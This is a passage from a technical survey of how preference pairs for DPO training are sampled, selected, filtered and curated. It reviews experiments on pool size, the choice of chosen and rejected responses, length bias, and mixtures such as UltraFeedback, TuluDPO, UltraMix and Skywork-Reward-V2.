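Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested the usual rule with increasing numbers of samples. They used four starting models, sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts and scored them with ArmoRM. When the pools were small, adding samples helped every model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

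| Starting model | Before DPO | Best and worst of 2 | Best and worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 7.50% | 10.69% | 16.58% |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 6.90% | 15.12% | 16.03% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.75% | 31.86% | 45.23% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.63% | 21.97% | 30.96% |

The gains then stopped. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 46.88% with 20 samples but fell to 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400. The Llama SFT model fluctuated, the Mistral SFT model declined, and Mistral Instruct improved slightly before declining.

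To find a better rule, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and marked seven points in each prompt's reward distribution: the lowest reward, the highest reward, and the responses nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven points form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained 84 models. They repeated 11 of the combinations on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400 samples, with these length-controlled win rates:

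| Rejected response | Chosen: highest | Chosen: near μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| Near μ − 2σ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| Near μ − σ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| Near μ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| Near μ + σ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| Near μ + 2σ | 28.42% | – |

They conclude that the chosen response should come from the top of the distribution and that a rejected response at μ − 2σ is crucial. The table supports the first claim better than the second. When the highest response is chosen, any rejected response between μ − 2σ and μ gives nearly the same result. Results are clearly worse only when the rejected response is the lowest one or close to the top.

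Their practical recipe rejects the lowest-reward response of five random samples and chooses the highest-reward response of all N. They call the lowest of five a proxy for μ − 2σ, but if rewards follow a bell curve, it averages only 1.16σ below the mean. The recipe worked anyway, which is further evidence that the rejected response's exact position matters little. Win rates rose for all four models as N increased from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct between 100 and 200. With a second reward model, Skywork, the gains levelled off.

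The gain is modest for the amount of sampling. With 400 samples and a rejected response near μ − 2σ, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 3.9 points higher than in the team's own five-sample run. But the SimPO paper, which introduced a variant of DPO without a reference model, had already reported 48.2% for DPO with five samples, only 0.9 points lower. SimPO itself scored higher still with five samples, at 53.7%. On academic tests such as grade-school mathematics, the number of samples made almost no difference.

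Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one to overfitting. These pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets they compared, and they argue that a very wide reward gap saturates the loss, so the model stops learning from the pair. This treats the reward model's scores as the rewards in the DPO loss, but that loss contains the policy's implicit rewards. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that if training starts from the reference model, the implicit margin at the first update is zero for every pair, however far apart the scores are. The loss can saturate only after the policy has learned to separate the two responses.

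A simpler explanation is that the worst of 400 responses is often broken in an unusual way. The policy quickly learns to tell such a response from a good one, and avoiding a fault that appears once in 400 samples does little to improve ordinary answers. Responses with rewards near μ − 2σ or μ are more likely to have common faults. *Finding the Sweet Spot* does not describe the lowest-scoring responses, so this explanation remains a guess.

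### How much the chosen response matters

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (August 2025) begins with a theoretical result. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the share of response $y$ among the chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ its share among the rejected ones. If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

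This holds even if the judge's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The paper uses it to argue that the rejected responses often matter little. Take four kinds of answer that the reference model is equally likely to write, with β = 1:

| | Good | Fair | Rambling | Rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen responses | 60% | 38% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of rejected responses, dataset 1 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 10% |
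| Policy after DPO, dataset 1 | 68% | 29% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Share of rejected responses, dataset 2 | 20% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Policy after DPO, dataset 2 | 68% | 29% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The two datasets contain very different rejected responses, but the policy writes good answers equally often. In the formula, however, doubling an answer's share among the chosen responses has the same effect as halving its share among the rejected ones. If rude answers made up only 0.1% of the rejected responses and rambling ones 49.9%, the ratio for rude answers would be 10, and the policy would be rude 70% of the time. The rejected responses therefore need to cover the faults that occur among the chosen ones.

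The paper also argues that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can get. When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the policy reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. At the usual β of 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. An answer twice as common among the chosen responses as in the reference model then gains a factor of 1,024, so the policy can concentrate on the best chosen responses and exceed their average.

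Another theorem shows that when the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones, training with a small β amounts to SFT on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. Lowering the probability of random samples from the policy has no effect on average, because the policy's probabilities must still add up to one. In the experiments, this form of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for plain SFT on the same chosen responses.

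That result need not carry over to pairs in which the policy wrote both responses. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the best of 64 samples did much worse than training on pairs. A policy can learn a lot by imitating a stronger model's responses, but it has less to gain from imitating its own, so the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses matters more.

For the main experiments, the researchers started from the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. They collected five responses to each prompt from several sources, sorted them into five tiers with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and then varied one side of the pair at a time. These are the length-controlled win rates, averaged over three runs; the starting model scored 12.7%.

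| Chosen / rejected tier | Open Assistant 2 (4,603 prompts) | UltraFeedback (41,633 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Best / high | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| Best / medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best / low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best / worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| High / worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium / worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low / worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, lowering the rejected tier from high to worst reduced its average reward by 5.3 points and raised the win rate by 2.9 points. Raising the chosen tier from low to best increased its average reward by 4.0 points and the win rate by 10.7 points. Per point of reward, improving the chosen response raised the win rate about five times as much as worsening the rejected one. On Open Assistant 2, however, all seven mixtures lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions.

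Further datasets separated the quality of the chosen response from the size of the gap:

| Average reward, chosen | Average gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

The win rate drops with each drop in the quality of the chosen responses. Widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses while keeping the chosen ones the same added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

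Two other papers reach opposite conclusions from theory alone, so experiments are a better guide here. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO is more sensitive to the chosen response, while *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response can dominate the update. Both effects come from the logarithm in the loss. The same change in log-probability changes a likely response's probability more than an unlikely one's, while the same change in probability changes the unlikely response's log-probability more.

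### Mixing in on-policy pairs

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also tested adding on-policy responses to off-policy data. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the researchers sampled eight responses from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. If it scored above the existing chosen response, it became the new chosen response, and the previous chosen response replaced the rejected one. Otherwise, the sampled response replaced the rejected one.

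With high-quality chosen responses, the length-controlled win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when 10% of the pairs were on-policy, and to 39.2% when 20% were. The mathematics score rose by over a point, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two. For lower-quality chosen responses, the paper reports that the win rate rose from 25.8% to 27.7% with 10% on-policy pairs and 27.4% with 20%. The 25.8% baseline appears to come from the low/worst mixture, while the on-policy runs used medium-tier chosen responses. Compared with the medium/worst result of 26.7%, the gains are 1.0 and 0.7 points, respectively.

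A small share of on-policy pairs therefore seems to help mostly when the rest of the data is already good. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit comes from on-policy text or from the new pairing, which compares two strong responses. The researchers also didn't test shares above 20%, because earlier work had reported unstable training with too much on-policy data.

### Whether the two papers agree about the rejected response

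*Finding the Sweet Spot* calls the position of the rejected response crucial, while *What Matters in Data for DPO?* finds that its quality has little effect. Their results mostly agree when compared over the same range. In the first paper's 400-sample test, with the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, moving the rejected response from μ to μ − 2σ changed the win rate by only 0.9 points, which is as small as the effects in the second paper.

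The papers disagree about whether the worst responses make good rejected ones. On UltraFeedback, rejected responses from the worst tier worked best, whereas Xiao and colleagues found the lowest-scoring response a poor choice. Pool size may explain the difference, since the worst of 400 responses is usually an extreme outlier, while the worst of five seldom is. Pairing the highest with the lowest also worked well for Xiao and colleagues when they used 5 or 20 samples. But the papers also differ in whether the policy wrote the responses, so pool size may not be the whole explanation.

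A 2026 experiment in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* also found that the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' ratings matters little. It tested minimum gaps of one to five points. The strictest setting cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, peaking at three points. Each setting was run only once, and a larger minimum gap also shifted the chosen responses towards those of a stronger teacher model.

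Scores can still help choose pairs when answers are labelled only as correct or incorrect. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compared random pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer with pairs that the model had ranked for quality. Accuracy stopped improving halfway through training with random pairs and three quarters of the way through with ranked ones. DPO raised accuracy on a single attempt by 4.8% over SFT but lowered the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 11%, so the model's answers had probably become less varied.

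With up to about 20 samples, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one is a reasonable default. With a larger pool, it is better to avoid the very lowest response, and almost any other from the lower half can serve as the rejected one.

### Length imbalance within pairs

If the chosen response is usually the longer one, the policy can lower the loss by learning to write longer responses. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) measured the length gap in pairs where the chosen response came from a larger Qwen 3 model and the rejected one came from the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The chosen response was longer in about 81% of pairs, with a median difference of over 500 characters. In a comparison dataset for the Olmo 2 models, the figures were 55% and 64 characters.

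The simplest remedy is to filter pairs by length ratio. The LLM-jp-4 developers dropped every pair in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. In the worked set, this filter would remove the pair of A and H, because A is 5.8 times as long as H. A team could instead pair A with G, the lowest-scoring response within the limit (a ratio of 1.4). This would keep the prompt in the dataset but reduce the reward gap from 7 to 4.5.

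Other remedies change the reward or the loss. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared two of them on repeated DPO, which alone produced answers averaging 1,709 characters. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward cut the average only to 1,689 and lowered the length-controlled win rate from 13.1% to 12.2%. R-DPO, which adds a length term to the DPO loss, cut the average to 1,613 with almost no change in the win rate.

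A stronger correction for length can go too far. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained models on the human-labelled MultiPref dataset and found that DPO made answers 68 tokens longer with an 8-billion-parameter model and 96 tokens longer with a 0.5-billion one. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the increase, but the policy then favoured the shorter response on pairs that differed in length. Reward models can overcorrect too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured verbose answers, while some newer ones penalise them even when they are correct. A team should therefore check whether its own pairs favour longer or shorter responses before applying a length penalty.

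### Near-identical pairs

Two responses can be close in score, in wording or in both. If they are identical, their implicit rewards always match, so the loss stays at 0.69 and the pair doesn't change the policy. If they differ only in "Tuesday" and "Thursday", the shared words before the difference cancel out, and training acts on the day and whatever follows it. This is useful if one of the days is a factual error, but has almost no value if both are acceptable.

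Similar wording also carries a risk, because lowering the rejected response's probability may lower the chosen response's too. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that raising one response's probability also raised that of responses with similar meaning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies similarity between chosen and rejected responses as an important reason why the probability of chosen responses often falls during DPO.

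Teams usually remove duplicates and set a minimum gap in score between the two responses. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on models that read text from images, describes such a minimum but no maximum, on the grounds that very unequal pairs still carry a useful signal. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) keeps only pairs whose difference in log-probability under the reference model falls in the central 95%. No single threshold suits every model. In *$\xi$-DPO* (2026), the margin that covered 99.9% of the pairs was 0.45 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama 3.

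Yang and colleagues got better results from small margins, which can be consistent with requiring a minimum gap. They measured the policy's implicit margin, and a pair can have a small implicit margin but a large gap in quality. Suppose the policy separates A from H by an implicit margin of 3, but A from F by only 0.2. DPO gives the first pair a weight of 0.05 and the second a weight of 0.45, so the policy may learn more from A and F, although their gap in reward is only half as large. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that existing methods typically select pairs by implicit reward, and considers which rule would provably improve the true objective.

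### Prompts whose samples all score alike

Some prompts are so easy or so hard that every response gets about the same score. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest still produces a pair, but its label may be noise. If eight equally good responses have scores that differ only through random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest and lowest will be about 0.57 apart on average. With 400 responses, the average difference will be about 1.2. The minimum score gap for keeping a pair should therefore rise with the number of samples.

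The usual remedy is to drop such prompts. *BEACON* (2025) excludes a prompt if all 16 responses have identical scores. It also describes an adaptive scheme that starts with three samples and draws more, up to 16, only when they seem worth the extra computation. Strict filters can remove much of a small dataset. *Q-Reflector* (2026) required both a correct and an incorrect response to each input, and its 880 training examples yielded only 559 pairs, even though an input could supply two.

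A single outlier can create a wide gap between a prompt's highest and lowest rewards, so a wide gap does not guarantee that the prompt is informative. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) measures how much the probability of one response beating another varies across a prompt's samples. This variance is near zero when all responses score alike and cannot exceed 0.25. Across several sizes of reward model, choosing prompts by this variance gave better models than choosing the half with the widest reward gaps.

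Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each response's reward with the average for its prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt whose responses all receive the same reward. It is less clear how much further to filter. *ReNCE* (2026) reports a significant benefit from keeping only prompts that the model gets wrong at least half the time. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a filter for prompts with a predicted success rate near one half. The filter helped in four of the five settings where the candidate prompts were mostly hard, by moving training towards easier prompts, but in none of the seven settings where the candidates were mostly easy.

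### Training on more than two responses

A team can also avoid choosing a single pair by training on the whole ranking. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to K responses by treating a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all K, then the best of the rest, and so on. With $r_i$ as the reward of the response in position $i$, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(y_1 \succ \cdots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

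Replacing each $r_i$ with the policy's implicit reward and taking the negative logarithm gives a loss for the full list. *Follow the Winners* (2026) notes that DPO is the special case where the list has two responses.

Suppose three responses have implicit rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, in the recorded order. The chance of picking the first from all three is 0.51, and the chance of then picking the second over the third is 0.62. The ranking therefore has a probability of 0.32 and a loss of 1.15. At the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero, the probability is 1/6 and the loss is 1.79.

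When a judge has identified only the best response, the first factor is enough. *STAIF* (2026) uses this form to train on one chosen response against several unranked rejected ones. The loss pushes down each rejected response in proportion to its share of the sum, which is 0.31 for the second response in the example and 0.19 for the third. It therefore concentrates on the rejected responses that the policy currently favours, without a separate selection rule.

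Longer rankings are more likely to contain errors. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a correction for doubtful rankings and reports that it makes larger candidate sets more reliable, without hurting performance when the labels are clean. As with Bradley-Terry, adding the same amount to every response's score leaves the listwise loss unchanged. *ECHO* (2026) studies a version of this loss that scores responses by average log-probability with no reference model, and links these shared shifts in score to a collapse in the model's vocabulary.

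More comparisons per prompt do not replace more prompts. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets. DPO never improved on the SFT model with 325 pairs from 65 prompts, but it raised the score by 0.28 points with 65 pairs from a 50–50 split of the data. Both the model and the differences were tiny, but the result fits the West-of-N experiments, where using very few prompts cancelled the benefit of a larger pool.

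## How curated preference mixtures are built and filtered

A curated mixture starts from existing preference pairs. Most of those pairs began as sampled responses that a judge compared, so curation overlaps with the sampling methods above. The curator then decides which pairs to keep, which labels to trust and how much of each task to include.

### How UltraFeedback turns ratings into pairs

UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues released in 2023, supplied the prompts or labels for many of the experiments above. It has over 60,000 prompts from public collections such as FLAN, Evol-Instruct and TruthfulQA. For each prompt, four models chosen from a pool of 17 each generated an answer. GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

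The ratings still have to become pairs. Here are four invented answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.50 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.50 |

A common rule takes the answer with the highest average as the chosen response and picks one of the other three at random as the rejected response. The gap between their averages is 2.0 if the rejected response is D but only 0.25 if it is B or C. A curator who weighted truthfulness more heavily could make B the chosen response without collecting new ratings. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback sometimes have the same score, which makes the label arbitrary.

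This procedure is close to best-of-N with N = 4 and GPT-4 in place of the reward model. The main difference is that four different models write the answers, and the model a team wants to train is usually not among them.

### Tulu 3 and its on-policy responses

Tulu 3 is a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. Its developers extended UltraFeedback's procedure with new prompts and used GPT-4o as the judge. They also added responses from Tulu's own SFT model, which appear in most of the datasets in the 8-billion-parameter model's mixture. In their ablations, mixtures with these on-policy responses gave better results than a mixture with responses only from other models.

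The released mixture, TuluDPO, has 272,898 pairs from at least seven datasets, including UltraFeedback and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Some of the responses were sampled from Tulu, so they are on-policy only for Tulu. If a team uses the mixture to train a Qwen model, all of the data is off-policy.

### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

Some newer open recipes don't need a judge. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 developers paired responses from a large and a small Qwen 3 model and assumed that the larger model's response was better.

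The idea behind this is delta learning. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng and colleagues argue that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes. To test this, they paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the pairs. The trained model matched Tulu 3, whose preference data relied on much stronger models.

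The formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss, from *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows how DPO can improve a policy even when the chosen responses are less accurate than the policy's own. Suppose a policy answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time, while the chosen responses are correct 60% of the time and the rejected ones 40%. Imitating the chosen responses would lower the policy's accuracy to 60%. With β = 1, DPO instead multiplies the probability of a correct answer by 60/40 and that of a wrong answer by 40/60. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the policy is correct 84% of the time.

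DPO amplifies every other difference between the two models in the same way. If the larger model writes longer answers, uses more headings or refuses more requests, the policy moves in those directions too. The length gap that *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* measured is an example.

Delta learning saves little on labels when a model does the judging, since GPT-4o could label 272,898 pairs for about $300 at the price Raghavendra and colleagues paid. Its greater attraction is that it needs no model stronger than the one being trained. The quality of the chosen responses still matters, however. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that improving the chosen responses helped much more than widening the gap between chosen and rejected ones, and Olmo 3's developers took their chosen responses from a strong model.

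Not every recent recipe follows this approach. The LLM-jp-4 developers, for example, used West-of-N.

### Five datasets with the same training

Papers that introduce preference datasets usually test them on different models with different settings, which makes the datasets hard to compare. Djuhera and colleagues trained the same models by DPO on five public datasets:

- TuluDPO.
- ORPO, a selection of 44,218 highly rated pairs from other public datasets. Its name comes from a training method related to DPO.
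- UltraFeedback.
- HelpSteer2, which the study calls HelpSteer. It has 10,681 prompts, and people rated the responses.
- Code-Preference-Pairs, with over 55,000 pairs. The rejected response is a program with deliberately inserted bugs, and the chosen one is a working version with explanatory comments.

The two main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both first fine-tuned on Tulu 3's SFT data. The score is the average over 14 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and code. UltraMix is the study's own mixture of the five datasets.

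| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Code-Preference-Pairs gave Llama its best score on HumanEval, a programming test, at 70.68% compared with 57.93% for the SFT model. But it lowered Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 54.95% to 45.05%. TuluDPO was the only one of the five datasets to improve Llama's instruction following substantially, from 72.45% to 80.35% on IFEval.

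The comparison is not entirely fair, even with fixed settings. Each main model trained for one pass over its dataset in batches of 128 pairs, which gave about 2,100 training steps for TuluDPO but about 83 for HelpSteer, which had one pair per prompt. HelpSteer's low score may therefore be due as much to its size as to the quality of its pairs. Its pairing rule may also have lowered the score, because Djuhera and colleagues averaged its human ratings to decide which response was better, and two of the five rated attributes are complexity and verbosity, which do not always make a response better.

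Results were similar for six further models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which had been through their own developers' SFT training. TuluDPO was the best of the original datasets for all six, and UltraMix did better still. UltraMix beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points across all eight models. ORPO beat UltraFeedback on seven of the eight according to the individual benchmark scores, although the study's summary table appears to swap the two datasets for the six additional models. Preference training did not always help, as training on UltraFeedback lowered SmolLM 3's average from 46.61 to 45.69.

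These results also suggest that TuluDPO does not need on-policy responses to work. It added 3.9 points to the Llama model, a close relative of the Tulu model that wrote the on-policy responses. But it added 4.3 points each to SmolLM 3 and the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2, for which every response was off-policy.

None of the 14 benchmarks uses a judge to compare open-ended answers, so their scores are not comparable to the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates in the earlier experiments.

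### What a disputed label means

Djuhera and colleagues also checked the labels with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, it gave the chosen response the higher score in only about 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, where a bug often makes one response clearly worse.

The study calls FsfairX independent, but FsfairX's training data included UltraFeedback. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also tested it alongside many other reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and it scored only 63.1% on a set of 16,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena. When FsfairX disagrees with a label, either may be wrong.

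Suppose that 90% of a dataset's labels are right, the reward model is right on 75% of pairs, and their errors are independent.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model agrees with the label | 67.5% | 2.5% |
| Reward model disagrees | 22.5% | 7.5% |

They would agree on 70% of pairs, although only 10% of the labels are wrong. Removing every disputed pair would raise the accuracy of the remaining labels from 90% to 96%. But three quarters of the removed pairs would have correct labels, and many of them might be difficult cases that the policy could learn from. Reversing the disputed labels would be much worse, since it would make most of them wrong.

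### The UltraMix recipe

To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues first had Llama 3.3 70B label every prompt by task, difficulty and quality. Quality here means how clear and specific the prompt is. They then filtered and combined the five datasets:

1. Keep a pair if its prompt is rated good or excellent, if its difficulty is above "very easy", and if FsfairX scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one.
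2. Within each dataset, keep the pairs whose chosen response scores above the 25th percentile. For Code-Preference-Pairs the cut-off is the 80th percentile, so that code does not dominate the mixture.
3. Where several pairs have the same prompt, keep the one with the highest-scoring chosen response. This left 170,000 pairs.
4. Add 17,000 pairs, mainly to strengthen mathematics and code.
5. Add 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning. Their prompts may be of only average quality, but their chosen responses must score above the 70th percentile.

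UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. TuluDPO supplied 81% of its pairs, so UltraMix is largely a filtered version of that dataset. The next table shows how the successive versions affected Llama's overall average and its scores on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | TuluDPO | 170,000 pairs | 187,000 pairs | 190,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 | 53.96 | 54.16 | 55.36 | 56.04 |
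| IFEval (instruction following) | 80.35 | 79.38 | 80.19 | 81.13 |
| MATH | 22.66 | 21.22 | 22.03 | 23.56 |
| HumanEval (code) | 67.24 | 65.61 | 68.06 | 69.05 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.78 | 61.45 | 63.85 | 63.32 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 40.46 | 44.68 | 44.21 | 44.96 |

The first version barely beat TuluDPO on average and did worse on instruction following, mathematics and code. With Qwen, it again did worse on instruction following and code, but it raised the MATH score from 43.13% to 47.55%.

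Djuhera and colleagues attribute the shortfall to what the filters removed. Information seeking made up 38.3% of TuluDPO but 31.4% of the first version, and reasoning fell from 9.1% to 5.6%. (Another table in the paper gives much larger drops, but its TuluDPO shares conflict with the rest of the study.) Since the first version was also smaller, it had about half as many information-seeking pairs. The number of coding pairs rose from about 34,000 to 37,000, so a shortage of code examples cannot explain the lower code scores. This fits the researchers' view that training on instruction following helps with other tasks, including code.

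The extra 0.68 points on Llama after the mixture grew from 187,000 to 190,000 pairs cannot be credited to the last 3,000 instruction-following pairs alone, as the study does, because the rest of the mixture also appears to have changed. TuluDPO's share rose from 76.17% to 81.13%, or by about 12,000 pairs, while UltraFeedback's contribution fell by about 9,000. Removing duplicates may have replaced many UltraFeedback pairs with TuluDPO pairs that had the same prompts.

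TruthfulQA and BBH account for 38% of UltraMix's total gain over TuluDPO on Llama. Some of the TruthfulQA gain may come from overlap, because UltraFeedback took some of its prompts from that benchmark. Overlap is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, since training on UltraFeedback alone gave a TruthfulQA score of only 50.26%.

### Which filters failed on their own

Djuhera and colleagues also trained models on versions of the mixture that left out some of the filters:

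| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Reward-order filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Quality filter and task balancing, no reward-order filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Quality, difficulty and reward filters, no task balancing (170,000 pairs) | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| Full recipe (190,000 pairs) | 56.04 | 62.05 |

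Removing pairs whose labels conflict with FsfairX's scores gave the worst result when it was the only filter. Llama's MATH score fell to 13.82%, compared with 22.66% for TuluDPO. But leaving this filter out of the full recipe lowered performance by 3.2 points on Llama and 3.3 on Qwen. The filter seems to help only after the quality and task filters have been applied.

Task balancing and the other late additions mattered most. On Llama, 1.9 points of UltraMix's 2.1-point lead over TuluDPO appeared between the 170,000-pair version and the final one. The results do not include a model trained on all five datasets combined without filtering. TuluDPO is a strong baseline but only one of the five sources, so the table does not separate the effect of filtering from the effect of mixing.

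The study also compares its approach with RIP, a method that keeps the pairs with the widest reward gaps. One part of that comparison is unreliable, because the scores for RIP combined with UltraMix's quality filter are identical to those of the 170,000-pair version on all 14 benchmarks and for both models. A separate test on HelpSteer3, a newer human-labelled dataset, is more informative. The table gives Llama's averages on two groups of six benchmarks:

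| Training data | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| All HelpSteer3 pairs | 63.46 | 39.21 |
| Pairs with the widest reward gaps | 63.22 | 37.70 |
| Pairs whose order the reward model confirms | 63.98 | 39.61 |

Confirming the order of each pair helped a little, but requiring a wide gap between the two responses made results worse. Part of that harm may come from having fewer pairs, since requiring a wide gap removes more of the data.

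### People and machines curating together

Skywork-Reward-V2 applies curation on a much larger scale, but to train reward models rather than policies. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million public preference pairs from over 40 sources. More than 99% of these pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models. They kept 26 million pairs after a two-stage process.

The first stage had eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. Language models began by describing each pair: its task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge it. Each round then went as follows:

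1. People check a small set of pairs, using search engines and language models where needed. They make the final decision themselves. These are the gold labels.
2. The team trains a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tests it on the gold pairs.
3. For each gold pair, the system retrieves similar unlabelled pairs, with more of them where the reward model did badly.
4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.

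If the reward model gives the correct label a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, step 3 retrieves eight similar pairs. If $p$ is above 0.5, it retrieves $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, so a gold pair with $p = 0.6$ leads to four new pairs and one with $p = 0.95$ leads to one. Most of the labelling effort goes to the kinds of pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

The second stage was automated. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair could stay as it was. Otherwise, language models judged it again. The team also trained a second reward model on the gold labels alone, then kept pairs whose original label matched this model's choice and was supported by either the language models or the first reward model.

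Each human-checked pair cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 and took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, for a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels and $8,000 to $80,000. Some of the paper's authors worked as annotators without pay, so another team might spend more.

### Why more pairs did not help without curation

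Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared curated and uncurated data using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved on the initial reward model, whereas scores kept rising with curated data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

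Combining public datasets did not help either. A reward model trained on all of them averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, while one trained on a single Olmo 2 mixture averaged 69.4. Reward models trained on UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 mixture averaged 68.8 and 68.7, although TuluDPO was clearly better for training policies in the five-dataset study. So a dataset that is no better for training a reward model can still be better for DPO.

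The team tested the parts of its method in the first round of curation. Filtering with language models alone raised the average score by only 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, what mattered was how the people worked:

| Human curation | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting reward model) | 71.0 | – |
| Annotators see only the conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
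| Annotators also see the descriptions of the pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

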